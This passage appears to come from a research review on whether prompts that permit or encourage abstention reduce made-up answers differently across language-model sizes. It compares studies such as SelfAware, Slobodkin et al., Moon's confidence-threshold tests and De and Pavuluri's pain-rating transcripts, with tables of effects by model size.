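The clearest comparisons across sizes come from four GPT-3 models and four InstructGPT models, which were further trained to follow instructions. In both series, larger models were better at recognizing unanswerable questions under all three types of prompt. The benefit of worked examples also grew with size. For the largest GPT-3 model, adding instructions and worked examples to the question raised the F1 score by about 28%.

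This is some evidence for a gradual effect, though only from four sizes per series. There are also two problems with the scores:

- A program marked a reply as uncertain if it resembled sentences taken from GPT-3 and InstructGPT replies. Worked examples may have taught larger models to use phrases the program recognized.
- Even the largest model in the InstructGPT series answered only 10.6% of the "answerable" questions correctly. Sensible doubt about the other 89% would have lowered its score.

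SelfAware therefore tests whether a model can identify questions that nobody can answer definitively, rather than gaps in its own knowledge. A model that expressed doubt about every question would score an F1 of about 47 out of 100, compared with 75 for GPT-4 and 85 for two human volunteers.

Training could again matter more than size. Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, outscored the original LLaMA 65B.

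Slobodkin and colleagues found the opposite trend with questions about supplied passages. The table shows how many points their hint added to each model's F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions.

| Model | SQuAD | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B) | 54.2 | 79.9 | 66.5 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 46.0 | 70.1 | 60.5 |
| OPT-IML (30B) | 41.5 | 63.5 | 37.0 |

On all three tests, the hint helped less as models got larger. The 30B model scored highest on Natural Questions and MuSiQue without the hint, but the 11B model led on both with it, although by only 0.3 points on Natural Questions.

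The trend depends on the form of the prompt and may also reflect the models' different families. When the researchers added two worked examples to both versions, the hint's gain on SQuAD was 39 points for the 11B model, 25 for the 20B and 69 for the 30B. On MuSiQue, the gain was still smallest in the 30B model. The study shows that such a hint can have a large effect at 11 billion parameters, which rules out a general threshold above that size for this kind of question.

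### Do larger models follow the stated confidence threshold?

Moon's main experiment covered models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but a smaller exploratory test included models with up to 32 billion. Three model families had both a smaller and a larger model. The table shows percentage-point changes in abstention, calculated from rounded rates. "Line" again means the instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

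| Model | Effect of stating the rule (t = 0.75) | Effect of raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 | The same, with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | +5 | 0 | −1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +30 | −3 | +1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +58 | −12 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +58 | 0 | +1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Qwen3 14B | +10 | 0 | +3 |

The rule made the larger OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models abstain much more than the smaller ones, but size made no difference in the OLMo 3 pair. OLMo 3 responded strongly at 7 billion parameters, so testing only OLMo 2 could wrongly suggest a size threshold between 7 and 32 billion. None of the larger models abstained much more as t rose.

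OLMo 2 32B still did well under the rule, scoring 0.33 points per question, while all 12 small checkpoints scored below zero at t = 0.75. Never answering scores zero. But OLMo 2 32B declined 40% of questions at t = 0.5 and 37% at t = 0.9, so its good score came from declining at a nearly fixed rate, not from adjusting to t.

Larger models followed the rule more closely than small ones when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct. On the scale where 1 means following it perfectly, the 14B models Qwen3 and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31, while the small checkpoints averaged 0.037. In three families, the larger model responded more than the smaller one. But when Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 had to judge their own answers, with the line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only about 3 percentage points. They could compare a supplied number with t to some extent,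 but made little use of this ability without one.

Each pair has only two sizes, which is too few to show the shape of a curve. The test with supplied probabilities used only 20 questions for the larger models. Moon also ran the 32B models at reduced numerical precision, which can lower scores slightly.

### A prompt that helped only the smallest model

De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, asked seven models to rate each speaker's pain from 1 to 10, or abstain, using transcripts that gave no clue to the answer. The speakers were volunteers who had read neutral sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks", while holding one hand in cold or warm water. A simple classifier could detect some pain from the sound of the voices, but did no better than chance with the transcripts.

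Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the transcripts when the prompt said that abstaining was acceptable and often correct, and on 58% when it did not. The other six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, abstained on at least 97% under every cooperative wording. Permission to abstain therefore prevented invented scores in about a third of cases for Llama but in at most 3% for the others. Because the other models made almost no errors even without permission, the test could not have detected a size threshold above Llama's 8 billion parameters.

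The models differed again when told that a doctor urgently needed a number and that abstaining was not an option. Llama abstained on only 15% of transcripts, averaged over three wordings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 37%. Llama gave a score with at least 70% confidence in 76% of trials and Gemini in 53%, compared with at most 15% for any other model. De and Pavuluri point out that size doesn't fully explain this, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model but reported low confidence when it gave a score.

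Wording mattered here too. GPT-5.2 abstained on 18% of transcripts with one version of the urgent request and on 100% with another.

### Has anyone fitted a breakpoint?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted a breakpoint to the effect of a prompt meant to reduce hallucination across a range of model sizes. The two studies with the best ranges of sizes mostly measured bias, toxicity and preferences between responses. The studies that measured abstention included at most four sizes from one model series. Kadavath and colleagues used four model sizes to study how well models judge their own answers, but their results don't show whether a prompt makes models act on those judgments.

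| Study | Sizes and recipe | Outcome | Wordings | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | 7, shared recipe | Preferred responses, TruthfulQA, toxicity, code | One main prompt | A gradual effect on preferred responses; neither on TruthfulQA |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 8, shared recipe | Bias | One instruction per test, with and without a reasoning step | A size threshold on Winogender, for these models |
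| Liu and colleagues | 7, from four families | Unbiased answers | Three on Winogender | Neither |
| Yin and colleagues | 4 in each of two main series | Recognizing unanswerable questions | Three types of prompt | A gradual effect, weakly |
| Slobodkin and colleagues | 3, from three families | Recognizing unanswerable questions | One hint, with and without examples | Neither |
| Moon | 2 in each of three families | Abstention as t changes | With and without the "I abstain" line | Neither |
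| De and Pavuluri | 7 separate models | Abstention on uninformative transcripts | Three cooperative, nine under pressure | Neither |
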